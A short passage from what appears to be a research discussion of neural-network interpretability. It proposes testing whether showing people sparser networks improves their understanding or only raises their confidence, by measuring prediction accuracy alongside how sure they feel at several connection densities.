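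Wong and colleagues asked their workers how confident they were, but used the answers only to give more weight to confident votes. To test directly whether fewer connections help, researchers could show people the same network at several densities, ask them to predict its output for new inputs, and record how sure they are. If people were right 60 percent of the time at every density but became surer as more connections were hidden, hiding connections would have increased their confidence but not their understanding.
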